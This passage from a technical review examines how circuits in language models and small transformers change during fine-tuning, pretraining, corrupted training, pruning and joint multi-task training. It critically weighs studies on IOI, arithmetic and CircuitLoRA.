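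Most of the new components appeared in the middle and later layers. Connections appeared and disappeared mainly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Connections also changed more than components under full fine-tuning, under two other methods that train few parameters, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Of the three models, OPT-6.7B changed the most.

These results suggest rewiring, but some of the gap between components and connections comes from how the researchers counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as it has at least one connection. If a head loses nine of its ten connections and gains nine others, the list of components stays the same, but 18 connections have changed. Components will therefore look more stable than connections even if all the changes are noise. The change rate also adds up the changes between checkpoints, so a connection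 that drops out and returns counts twice.

To test how stable their circuits were, the researchers altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, for instance by changing a number, and searched for the circuit again. The connections overlapped much more in the base and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialized one. This is evidence that the method detects real structure in a trained model, but it doesn't show how much of the change between two checkpoints exceeds the normal variation between searches.

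The circuits in the base model were also highly faithful, at 77.5% on addition and subtraction and above 80% on most other tasks, even though the model got most of the answers wrong. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's predictions whether or not they are right, so high faithfulness is not evidence that the base model had a working mechanism for arithmetic.

The model could already do some arithmetic before fine-tuning, since an accuracy of 9.9% is far above chance when the answer can be any of several hundred numbers. The paper describes the fine-tuned circuits as new, but it doesn't test what the components do before and after training. It is therefore safer to say that arithmetic improved and the connections changed than that new circuits formed. This is compatible with the entity-tracking results, where most of the old heads stayed in the circuit and kept their functions, because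 heads can perform the same function with different connections.

### Giving the changed layers more capacity

If changes in connections drive the improvement, a model should benefit from extra trainable parameters in the layers where connections change most. The same researchers tested this with a method called CircuitLoRA. They fine-tuned the model once, compared its circuits before and after, and picked the five layers with the largest changes. They then trained the model again from the pretrained weights, with LoRA at rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 elsewhere. As a control, they gave the higher rank to five randomly chosen layers instead.

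| Task | Base model | LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | Higher rank in random layers | Higher rank in layers chosen from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction (up to 300) | 18.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

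The fine-tuned figures are averages over five random seeds. Choosing layers from the circuit gave the best result on every task and used fewer trainable parameters than LoRA at rank 16. It beat choosing random layers by half a point to over ten points.

Part of the gain may come from the learning rate. On most tasks, the researchers trained the chosen layers at a higher rate than ordinary LoRA, and at twice the rate on sequences, where the gain was largest. They do not report whether the random layers also had the higher rate. They used the same held-out problems to find the circuits and measure accuracy, so the choice of layers may slightly favour those problems. The results are still some evidence that the changes matter for performance, but they identify only useful layers, not useful connections.

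### Combining two circuits for a two-step task

Some tasks combine others. To solve (61 − 45) × 45, a model has to subtract and then multiply. If it reuses its circuits for subtraction and multiplication, the circuit for the combined task should resemble their union, the set of all connections in either circuit.

The researchers compared the union of the addition/subtraction and multiplication/division circuits with a circuit found directly on two-step problems. The union and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring connections. The addition/subtraction circuit shared only 51 of its top 100 with the multiplication/division circuit and 42 with the sequence circuit. Among the top 1,000, the union and the two-step circuit shared 470, compared with 357 and 286 for the other two pairs.

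These comparisons are a weak control because each compares two single-task circuits, whereas the union combines two circuits whose tasks use the same arithmetic notation as the two-step task. A better control would compare the two-step circuit with the union of two circuits that the two-step task doesn't need. The researchers also did not report how well the model solves two-step problems when everything outside the union is ablated, so the union's faithfulness is unknown.

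They used the union to choose which layers would get a higher rank in CircuitLoRA. The base model solved 0.9% of two-step problems, and LoRA at rank 16 raised this to 61.1%. With the higher rank in some layers, accuracy was 62.3% when those layers were random, 65.5% when they were chosen from the union, and 67.2% when they were chosen from the two-step circuit itself. The union was therefore a usable substitute for the two-step circuit in deciding where to add capacity.

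In a multi-task setting, the two operations would be general tasks, and the two-step problem would be a target task that could use both. The overlap suggests that training on the operations could strengthen connections that the target task needs. But each model in this experiment was trained on one dataset at a time, so it is still unknown whether joint training has that effect.

### Heads that join the IOI circuit

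*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* followed a circuit by hand through a much longer run of fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes over the data) and searched for the circuit again at seven points. As in the original IOI study, they used path patching and analyzed what each head does.

The new circuits reproduced at least 98% of the model's logit difference. They also grew, as more heads came to do the same work as the old ones. To measure how much the added heads contributed, the researchers ran each fine-tuned model with only the original circuit intact and compared the result with the new circuit's. The table shows five of the seven points. The last column, calculated from the researchers' figures, gives the share of the model's improvement that appears with the original circuit alone.

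| Epochs | Logit difference of the full model | Size of the new circuit, as a share of the model | Logit difference due to added heads | Share of the gain with only the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.92% | 1.20 | 70% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 1.95% | 2.20 | 78% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.98% | 1.48 | 89% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 2.25% | 0.37 | 100% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 2.68% | 0.41 | 99% |

The base model's logit difference was about 3.6. Between the third and the hundredth epoch, the circuit grew by over a third, but the contribution of the added heads fell from 2.20 to 0.41. The original heads accounted for nearly all of the improvement, so the growing list of heads is a misleading measure of how much the circuit changed. On entity tracking, by contrast, the original circuit accounted for less than half of the gain.

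The existing heads also became stronger. One Name Mover, head 9 in layer 9, attended much less to the repeated name and wrote the right one more strongly. The Negative Name Movers grew stronger too, even though they lower the right name's score. When the researchers copied the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model, one head at a time, the heads in the circuit performed the task better, so part of the improvement came from where the heads attended.

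One head, head 10 in layer 10, seems to have changed its function during fine-tuning. It began as a Backup Name Mover, but after three epochs it behaved like a Name Mover, and its direct contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The original Name Movers still copied the right name, and more strongly than before, so this isn't migration. It isn't formation either, because the backup head could already copy names.

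This model almost always preferred the right name in IOI before fine-tuning, so most of the training made it more confident in answers it already got right. A task that requires a new skill could produce quite different changes.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* also includes a small joint fine-tuning experiment. The researchers mixed the IOI sentences with about 213,000 samples from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and trained for one epoch. The logit difference reached 13.51, more than twice the 6.32 from one epoch on IOI alone, and the circuit was the same size in both models.

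The mixture contained about 34 times as many examples, so the model received many more updates, which could explain some of the apparently strong amplification by the general task. The study included no model trained on the stories alone, and no control with the same number of unrelated examples. Three other models, fine-tuned on instructions, mathematics papers and Wikipedia text, had logit differences of 5.39, 4.50 and 3.46, so general data can have a modest effect or none.

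### Damage from corrupted data and recovery

The same researchers also trained GPT-2 Small on IOI sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset, the right answer was replaced with a random name that did not appear earlier in the sentence, as in "Mark gave the flowers to Stephanie." In another, it was replaced with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave the flowers to Mark."

The random names made the model score different names almost equally. After three epochs, "Mary" had a logit of 21.70 on one example prompt, only slightly above four names absent from the prompt, which scored between 21.08 and 21.40. The Name Movers could no longer copy the right name. The researchers traced this to the S-Inhibition Heads, which had begun to steer the Name Movers away from both names in the prompt instead of only the repeated one.

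Five epochs of training on the repeated name reversed the task, lowering the average logit difference from 3.55 to −11.06. The Name Movers now raised the score of the repeated name instead of the correct one, and the Negative Name Movers now lowered the repeated name's score. Ablating the S-Inhibition Heads had hardly any effect. A few new heads contributed, including one in layer 8 that copied the repeated name, but most of the damage was in the original circuit.

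The two main groups of heads stayed in the circuit, but their effect on the answer reversed. Comparing component lists would have missed most of this change. Of the three structural changes, rewiring is the closest match, because the S-Inhibition Heads no longer controlled the Name Movers. But the Name Movers also attended to a different name, so both their inputs and their function had changed.

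Further training on correct sentences restored both models' ability to do the task, after three epochs for the random names and five for the repeated ones. The original heads regained their functions, and some were stronger than in the base model. The circuits found after recovery had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%. The same pattern appeared on the "greater than" task, where the researchers trained the model to complete a span of years with an earlier year. Most attention heads dropped out of the circuit, and feed-forward layers that had favoured later years began to favour earlier ones. Retraining on correct examples returned the heads to the circuit and made the feed-forward layers favour later years again.

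Recovery in the same heads suggests that corrupted training had left much of the old structure in place. The experiment doesn't show how much the remaining structure speeds up relearning, because it lacks a comparison model that never had the circuit. The earlier work on wrappers did include such a model, and the advantage varied a lot with how the model had solved the new task.

### Pruned concepts that return in other layers

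In the IOI experiments, the original heads were still available. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied what happens when a model loses the components it relies on. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

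DistilBERT recovered quickly after pruning. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of names it finds, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 when it was pruned. Two epochs of retraining raised the score to 0.915, and eight raised it to 0.928.

After retraining, the neurons that responded to place names were in different layers. Before pruning, they were most common in the last layer, where they made up 22% of neurons. After retraining, they made up only 9% there, and their highest share was 20%, two layers earlier. In DistilGPT2, their share similarly fell from 26% to 8% in the last layer and rose from 15% to 21% in the layer before. In GPT-2, they ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

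Many of the neurons that took over had responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron first responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining it responded to "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch its strongest responses included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues conclude that such neurons were "primed" for relearning, but they caution that the relationship is loose.

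This is the closest any of these fine-tuning experiments come to migration, and pruning forced it. With the most responsive neurons gone, the model could recover only by using others. Ordinary fine-tuning does not force a working circuit to change in this way. The measurements also identify neurons that respond to place names, which may not be the ones the labels depend on. In DistilGPT2, deleting the place-name neurons lowered F1 to 0.39, while deleting the same number of random neurons lowered it to 0.22, so the place-name neurons were not the model's most important ones.

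### Functions that move during pretraining

Functions sometimes move without any pruning if training goes on long enough. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a case in a small transformer. Early in training, a head in the first layer seemed to be responsible for predicting the word "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, a head in the next layer had taken over this function, although it had shown no sign of involvement earlier.

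Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for such changes in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They searched for circuits at 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Their four tasks were IOI, "greater than", subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They also scored individual heads on specific functions, such as copying a name or naming the next item in a sequence.

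The early checkpoints show attention heads forming. In most of the models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens. Name Movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at or just before the point where the models learned IOI. Models of very different sizes acquired these heads at similar points in training.

After that, functions moved between heads. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a Name Mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for naming the next item in a sequence lost that function while a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms may have helped maintain it, though they did not test this.

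They then tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They divided the IOI circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing that information on, and writing the answer. For each step, they calculated the effect of ablating the identified heads as a share of the effect of ablating every component that could contribute. This share generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer, with no sharp shifts when individual heads changed.

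Different heads therefore carried out roughly the same procedure. A study would find a large change here if it listed the heads, but almost none if it described the algorithm. The result covers only one family of models and one well-understood task, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. Larger models also tended to have more stable circuits, so turnover may be higher in Pythia-160M than in the models people use.

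Turnover also occurs in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced how the model recalls facts at 40 snapshots between 20 and 838 billion tokens of pretraining, and in the final model at 2,731 billion. They sorted heads by which predicted words each head contributed to. For example, "general" heads contributed throughout the sentence, while "answer-specific" heads contributed only to the answers to particular facts.

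The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. General heads were the most stable. Answer-specific heads changed the most, and their overlap between the last snapshot and the final model was only 0.2. The paper describes that snapshot as just before the final model, but nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate them.

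The feed-forward layers looked much steadier. All 32 were active throughout, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues point out that this steadiness may be an artefact of treating thousands of neurons as one component, which also inflates overlap between tasks. They assigned roles using a threshold, so a head can switch roles after a small change in its contribution. They also traced contributions without ablating anything, so a new role doesn't prove that the model depends on the head for it.

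### New heads in reasoning models

Developers often train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report that new attention heads emerge during this training. They studied distillation (training on a stronger model's output), supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers), mainly in Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

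They searched for circuits on mathematics problems and called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. After distillation, the circuit kept about two-thirds of the base circuit's heads and all of its feed-forward layers, and it gained many new heads. Supervised fine-tuning also added many heads. About half of them appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most stayed to the end. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few remained at the end.

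The two models received different prompts, which is the main problem with this comparison. For the base model, the clean prompts contained answers in the base model's style, and the corrupted ones contained the reasoning model's answers. For the reasoning model, the researchers swapped the two. Since different prompts can produce different circuits in the same model, some of the emergent heads may result from the swap rather than the training.

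Ablation gave mixed results. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing several emergent heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question out of 30. On the 2025 AIME, the score fell by three questions. On two larger tests, AMC and GPQA, ablating heads that belonged only to the base model's circuit lowered scores more than ablating the emergent ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ablating the emergent heads raised the 2024 AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

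The emergent heads mattered more after supervised fine-tuning, where ablating about ten of them often brought scores close to zero. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model depends on these heads, but they are newly formed only if they did nothing similar before training. Another experiment in the paper suggests that some of them did. Park and colleagues halved the base model's output from heads that emerged early in GRPO training. Its AIME score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its score on MATH, an easier test, rose from 56% to 63%. These heads already affected how the base model solved mathematics problems, so training may have changed their importance instead of giving them a new function. The researchers similarly say that GRPO mostly optimizes existing pathways.

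### Fine-tuning compared with pretraining

Circuits seem to move further in pretraining than in fine-tuning, but the studies measured movement in different ways, so their numbers are hard to compare. The overlap of only 0.2 for OLMo's answer-specific heads may partly reflect growth in the circuits rather than instability. The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B had an overlap of just 0.28 with its fine-tuned successor, mainly because the new circuit was much larger. OLMo's circuits also grew. Its general heads increased from 94 at the start to 233 at the end, so the overlap between the two sets could not exceed 0.40 even if every early head had kept its role.

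The contrast is clearer in tests of what individual heads do. In Pythia-160M, a Name Mover stopped copying names, and the model kept performing the task using other heads. In GPT-2 Small, the original Name Movers still copied names after 100 epochs of fine-tuning on IOI, and the original circuit accounted for about 99% of the gain. Even training on wrong answers mostly changed what the existing heads did, and they returned to their old functions afterwards.

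The amount of training could explain much of this difference. At about 20 tokens per sentence, 100 epochs of IOI fine-tuning come to roughly 13 million tokens. The Name Mover in Pythia-160M kept its function for 26 billion tokens, about 2,000 times as many, before losing it. The IOI study also used a low learning rate, and other work has found larger internal changes at higher rates. Circuits may therefore stay in place during fine-tuning because the training is short and uses a low learning rate, rather than because fine-tuning is a different kind of process from pretraining.

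If so, results from small fine-tuning runs may not hold for a multi-task run on billions of tokens, where a circuit has more opportunity to move. Researchers could test this by taking a Pythia checkpoint with known Name Movers and continuing its training on IOI alone, on general text alone, and on a mixture of the two. If they scored every head for name copying throughout, they could compare the three runs with each other and with pretraining.

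## Joint training in small transformers with known tasks

When researchers train small transformers on arithmetic or string puzzles, they know at least one exact method for each task and control what goes into the training mixture. With a pretrained language model, they usually don't know which algorithm a circuit should contain, and they can't take one task out of the pretraining data to see what changes. Small transformers also take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times, with different seeds and sizes.

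Most of these models were trained from scratch, not fine-tuned, so they can show whether tasks come to share components while their circuits form, but not how joint training changes existing circuits. Two experiments come closer to fine-tuning because they start from trained weights. One inserts a trained circuit into a larger model, and the other trains a model on easy tasks before a hard one.

### An addition circuit inside a larger model

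In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained two-layer transformers with three attention heads per layer to add numbers of five or more digits, then worked out the algorithm the models had learned. The main difficulty is that the model outputs its answer from left to right. To output the first digit of 555 + 448 = 1003, it must first compute that a carry from the last pair of digits will reach the front.

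The models sort each pair of digits $D_n$ and $D'_n$ into one of three classes:

$$
ST_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \quad \text{(carry)} \\ 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8 \quad \text{(no carry)} \\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9 \quad \text{(uncertain)} \end{cases}
$$

A pair that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, so its class depends on the pairs to its right. In the example, 5 + 8 produces a definite carry, so the two uncertain pairs to its left also produce carries. The model separately computes each pair's sum without carries, $(D_n + D'_n) \bmod 10$, and combines it with the carry from the right.

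Subtraction can follow the same plan, with borrows instead of carries and digit differences instead of digit sums. Equal digits are then the uncertain case. If the second number is larger, the answer is negative and the differences are reversed, $D'_n - D_n$.

Quirke and his co-authors copied the weights of a verified addition model into a larger, untrained one and trained the whole model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. It became almost perfectly accurate on both. They then ablated its nodes to see which kinds of question each one helped answer. A node is a head or feed-forward layer at one token position. The table gives the results for one model, which used 96 nodes, 48 of them inserted from the addition model. The last column is calculated from the researchers' totals.

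| Kind of question | Inserted nodes used | Other nodes used |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 of 48 (88%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 of 48 (83%) | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 of 48 (60%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |

Addition and positive-answer subtraction use 42 and 40 of the 48 inserted nodes, so at least 34 must serve both. Nodes that had computed the digit sum came to compute both digit differences as well. Quirke and colleagues proposed that such a node outputs all three possible digits, whatever the question. Other heads attend to the operator and the answer's sign, and the feed-forward layers use this information to select the right digit, a step the researchers had not confirmed when they proposed it.

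Whether this counts as component reuse depends on how narrowly one defines a function. All three calculations need the same pair of digits, so a head that fetches that pair performs the same function in each. Computing a sum from the pair is a different function from computing a difference, but one node may do both in parallel. Ablating the whole node removes both, so it can't separate their effects.

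### How far the insertion favours reuse

Training started with a working addition circuit in place and the other weights random. Subtraction could improve quickly by adapting nodes that already read the right digits, while a new circuit would have had to develop from random weights. The addition problems in the mixture also penalized any change that broke the inserted circuit. The experiment therefore shows that subtraction can use addition's components, but not that a model would learn to share them if it didn't start with a working addition circuit.

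However, subtraction also used many nodes outside the inserted circuit. Positive-answer subtraction used 83% of the inserted nodes and 63% of the others, a gap of 20 points, compared with 48 points for addition. The inserted circuit also had to change during training. Accuracy fell when the researchers restored the original weights of the inserted heads or feed-forward layers every 100 steps.

A later version of the paper tests the influence of insertion more directly. It includes 14 models that started with an addition circuit and nine trained from scratch on both operations. Nodes that served both operations appeared in both groups, so sharing does not require insertion, though insertion could still increase it.

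The later version also shows that these circuit maps were less complete for subtraction than for addition. In a six-digit model, keeping only the mapped nodes preserved 89% of the accuracy on addition, but only about 50% on subtraction with positive answers and 37% on subtraction with negative answers. Quirke and colleagues report closing this gap with further analysis, but counts of shared nodes based on the original maps may be wrong for subtraction.

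A useful control would insert a trained circuit of the same size that doesn't help with subtraction. If training on subtraction still adapted most of its nodes, much of the apparent reuse would come from starting with trained weights of any kind.

### Easy operations that make addition learnable

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) measured how large a transformer has to be to learn an operation, either alone or mixed with others. The operations are maximum (MAX), minimum (MIN), median (MED) and addition modulo *n*, which gives the remainder after dividing the sum by *n*. The February 2026 revision adds multiplication modulo *n*. The problems nest one operation inside another, as in MAX(3, MIN(7, 4, 9)) = 4. The models solve the innermost operation first and write out each step.

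For each mixture, the researchers trained models of many sizes and estimated the smallest size that learns the task. In the first version, a model counted as having learned the task if it reached 50% accuracy. In the revision, it must reach 80% of the accuracy at which larger models level off.

Addition alone was the hardest task. In the first version's experiments with modulus 26, it needed at least twice as many parameters as any mixture that included it. Mixtures containing addition became easier with each added operation. In the revision, successful pairings reduced the required model size by a factor of two to seven. The pattern also held with four attention heads instead of one.

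Mixing tasks can help even when the mixture has no more training examples and fewer addition problems. To test whether extra data explained the benefit, the researchers compared 900 addition problems with a mixture of 300 problems each of addition, maximum and median. With the mixture, a model reached 50% accuracy on unseen sums at a tenth of the size of models trained on the 900 addition problems, although those larger models reached about 80%.

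The embeddings (the vectors that first represent the numbers in the model) suggest an explanation. In models trained on maximum or median, the main directions of variation put the numbers in order. Models trained only on addition showed little visible structure, even when their accuracy was nearly perfect. Models trained on mixtures with addition had the ordering and also separated odd from even numbers. Comparing numbers requires knowing their order, so Both and colleagues suggest that the easy operations teach the model this order first and make a numerical method for addition easier to find. A model trained only on addition may instead memorize the sum of each pair. This could still work on the researchers' test of unseen triplets of numbers, because a model can add three numbers two at a time.

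They then trained a model on maximum and median alone and gradually replaced these with addition over 1,000 steps. With an embedding width of 48, the model was too small to learn addition from scratch, but it started learning addition as soon as the task appeared in training. Even a width of 24 was enough, which made the model about seven times smaller than one trained only on addition. As the easy tasks disappeared from training, the model lost the ability to do them but kept the ordered embedding.

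The training was sequential, so the easy tasks do not have to be present throughout for addition to benefit. A comparison of finished models could miss sharing of this kind, because by the end the model performed only one of the tasks and had no other working circuit to check for overlap.

### Pairings that do not help

Pairing an easy operation with a hard one usually helped, but pairing two hard ones usually did not. Multiplication was an exception. It helped addition when the modulus *n* was a composite number such as 42, but not when *n* was a prime such as 43.

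With modulus 42, wrapping a sum or product around doesn't change its remainder on division by 2, 3 or 7. A model can therefore work out whether an answer is even from whether the inputs are even. This rule fails with modulus 43 because 42 + 1 wraps around to 0, so an even number plus an odd one can give an even answer. The embeddings fit this explanation, grouping numbers by shared remainders for moduli 42 and 45 but showing no strong grouping for 43. In mixtures of addition and multiplication, clear groups appeared only where multiplication alone also produced them, so the grouping seems to have come from multiplication.

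Joint training with maximum helped models learn multiplication even with a prime modulus, presumably because the order of numbers does not depend on whether the modulus is prime. With some prime moduli, however, a mixture of maximum, addition and multiplication required a larger model than the individual tasks did.

These results are strong evidence that joint training can change how a model represents numbers, but weaker evidence about circuits. Every task has to use the same embedding, so the architecture forces some sharing there. The study didn't ablate heads or feed-forward layers to test whether maximum and addition also shared components after the embedding.

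### Shuffled addition and the claim about attention

If easy operations help because they teach the order of the numbers, they should not help a target task in which order is meaningless. Both and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers in the addition table. Each pair of numbers still had one fixed answer, and swapping the two still gave the same result, but the answer no longer followed from the numbers' values, so a model could only memorize it.

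In the first version's experiments with modulus 10, shuffled addition on its own required a slightly smaller model than real addition. Removing the numerical structure did not make the task harder, which supports the idea that models trained only on addition barely use that structure.

Small models learned to add when trained on real addition mixed with maximum and median, but mixing shuffled addition with the same operations did not produce this benefit. The revision reports the accuracy for the shuffled mixture as 60% in the main text and about 20% in a figure caption and an appendix. The 20% is the better figure for the target task because the appendix specifies that it was the highest accuracy on shuffled addition alone, with modulus 26. The 60% may include the easy operations, or it may be an error. With either figure, the models did not master the shuffled table.

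The first version also claimed that joint training shifts the model's reliance from feed-forward layers to attention. The revision keeps this claim only in an appendix. It rests on how large each block's output is relative to its input,

$$
r = \frac{\lVert f(x) \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} ,
$$

where *x* is the vector in the residual stream and *f*(*x*) is what the block adds to it. In the last layer of a three-layer model, the attention ratio was higher after joint training by 0.18 standard deviations, and the feed-forward ratio was lower by 0.34. These are small differences, and a large output may have little effect on the answer if later computation ignores it. Showing that the model relies less on its feed-forward layers would require ablating them in both models, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

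### Learning from longer examples of another task

In *Small Models, Smarter Learning*, joint training made a task learnable in a smaller model. Joint training can also extend what a model does with a task it has already learned. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers with six attention heads per layer on short examples of a main task and longer examples of an auxiliary task. They then tested the models on longer examples of the main task than any used in training.

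Models trained only to add numbers of up to 16 digits mostly failed on longer ones. Models often succeeded when they were also trained on two auxiliary tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where carries occur. These are roughly the two halves of the addition algorithm. Training on longer subtraction problems also helped.

In one control, the auxiliary problems had the same format as addition, but the model only had to copy the first number. Training on longer versions of these problems did not help the model handle longer sums. This is close to the ideal control for a general task because it matches the format and length while removing the useful computation.

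The string results show that the same auxiliary task can help one target task but not another. Training on longer examples of both string reversal and switching upper and lower case helped the model do both operations at once on longer strings. But training on longer reversals did not help it copy strings unchanged. Reversal and copying both move characters from the input to the output, but they read them from different places.

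Cai and colleagues also mean-ablated attention heads and found that transfer was associated with the two tasks depending on the same heads. They describe this result as initial evidence. Similar transfer appeared when they fine-tuned a pretrained model.

The benefit of joint training was unreliable. With the same data and five initializations, some runs generalized to longer problems and others did not, and accuracy at the new lengths fluctuated during training. A single pair of runs could therefore suggest a large benefit or none. In the addition experiments, transfer was strongest when the two tasks' maximum lengths differed by no more than a factor of two.

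### Three operations in one network

Other experiments found more separation. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) trained small transformers to compute $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$, all modulo 97. The three tasks shared every layer except the last, where each had its own output. The models memorized their training examples long before they could answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. Models with all 15 combinations of size and training settings eventually solved all three tasks.

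Xu looked for the directions in weight space that mattered most to each task. These are the main directions in which the gradient of that task's loss varies. He removed ten of them from the final weights by projection and measured the damage with a selectivity index,

$$
\mathrm{SI}_A = \frac{d_{\text{self}} - d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{self}} + d_{\text{other}}} ,
$$

where $d_{\text{self}}$ is the loss of accuracy on task *A* and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the average loss on the other two. An index of 1 means that only task *A* suffered. The average index was above 0.96 in every condition. Removing addition's directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 points and left the other tasks within 1% of their starting accuracy. Removing the directions for both addition and multiplication hardly affected $x^2+y^2$.

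The model kept most of its accuracy on addition after this intervention, so the ten directions are only part of what it uses for addition. It could still use the rest for the other tasks too.

Another experiment gave the opposite result. Xu collected the weights throughout training and found the main directions in which they had moved. Three to five of these directions were usually enough to reproduce most of the final model's accuracy. Removing any one of the first three destroyed the model's performance on all three tasks.

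This is weak evidence for sharing. The first direction alone accounts for 90–97% of the variation in the weights during training, so removing it undoes most of what the model learned. The model would then probably fail at any set of tasks, whether or not they shared components. The other two directions account for much less variation, so their effects are more informative. But each still changes many weight matrices at once and could combine separate pieces of all three tasks.

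The two results are compatible because the tasks can depend on different directions in weight space while training builds all of them together. Neither result identifies a head or feed-forward layer that two tasks use for the same function.

A companion paper, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), interprets the models as keeping the tasks in nearly separate subspaces. It also reports that the models learned multiplication first, then $x^2+y^2$, then addition. In the experiments on model size, however, multiplication with a prime modulus was consistently hard. The modulus 97 is also prime, so a task's difficulty evidently depends on the training setup and the measure as well as on the mathematics.

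The design of these experiments may encourage separation. Each input is only a pair of numbers, with no symbol for the operation, so the shared layers have to provide all three answers at once. If the answers occupied the same directions, they could interfere. A model given a plus or minus sign has to provide only one answer at a time and can use the same components for different purposes.

A small experiment posted to an online forum suggests that tasks can partly separate even when the input specifies the operation. Its author trained a one-layer transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 79. Such models often represent numbers as positions on circles, each with its own frequency. This model mainly used one frequency for addition and another for subtraction. The signal for subtraction was weak, and the author did not ablate either frequency, so the result is only a hint of separate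 pathways.

### Sparsity and separate modules

Training can also favour separation by penalising connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks on $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at the same time, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. Most were feed-forward networks without attention, but the study also included a small transformer. All started from random weights.

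In the main experiments, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each task's output changed. For each task, they selected the quarter of the weights in each matrix that had the largest effect. They excluded weights with almost no effect, so strong penalties could leave far less than a quarter selected. They then kept only one task's selected weights and set all the others to zero at once. The remaining subnetwork preserved much of the accuracy on that task and did worse on the others.

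The tasks were most separated near the output. Shi and colleagues used a score that rises as a weight's influence concentrates on one task. In the deepest hidden block, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first block remained much less specialized, with many weights serving several tasks. A faithful comparison of two tasks could therefore show sharing in early layers and separation in later ones.

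The transformer also contained task-specific subnetworks, although the drop in performance on other tasks varied. For this model, the researchers estimated each weight's importance from gradients instead of ablating it. The detailed results on depth come from the networks without attention.

Switching to an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, gave larger subnetworks that performed their own task worse. Ordinary weight decay resembles this penalty, so there is little reason to expect the same sharp separation in language models trained with it.

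Shi and colleagues also tested whether one task's subnetwork could contribute to another. They fed the output of the addition subnetwork, together with *a*, into the multiplication subnetwork to compute $a(a+b)$. With strong penalties, the combination matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that task without retraining. The subnetworks can therefore be reused, but because the researchers connected them themselves, the experiment doesn't show that the original network uses its own addition circuit to compute $a(a+b)$.

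Giving more weight to a task that forms part of another did not reliably help either. When the researchers multiplied the weight of $a+b$ in the loss by five, accuracy fell on that task and, on average, on the others. Doing the same for $ab$ raised accuracy on all five tasks.

### Which tasks come to share components

The best predictor of transfer in these experiments is whether both tasks need the same intermediate result. Addition and subtraction need the same pair of digits. Maximum and median need the numbers in order, and that order also seems to help with addition. Shuffled addition uses the same symbols but not their order, and it did not benefit in this way. The control that copied the first number of an addition problem shows that how alike two tasks look predicts transfer less well.

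Before training, researchers could list the intermediate results that each task's known algorithm requires and check which ones the tasks share. This would predict that marking carries helps addition, and that multiplication helps addition more with modulus 42 than with modulus 43. The method is less useful when a model could learn any of several algorithms. For example, a model trained only on addition apparently has little need for the order of the numbers, although at least one addition algorithm uses it.

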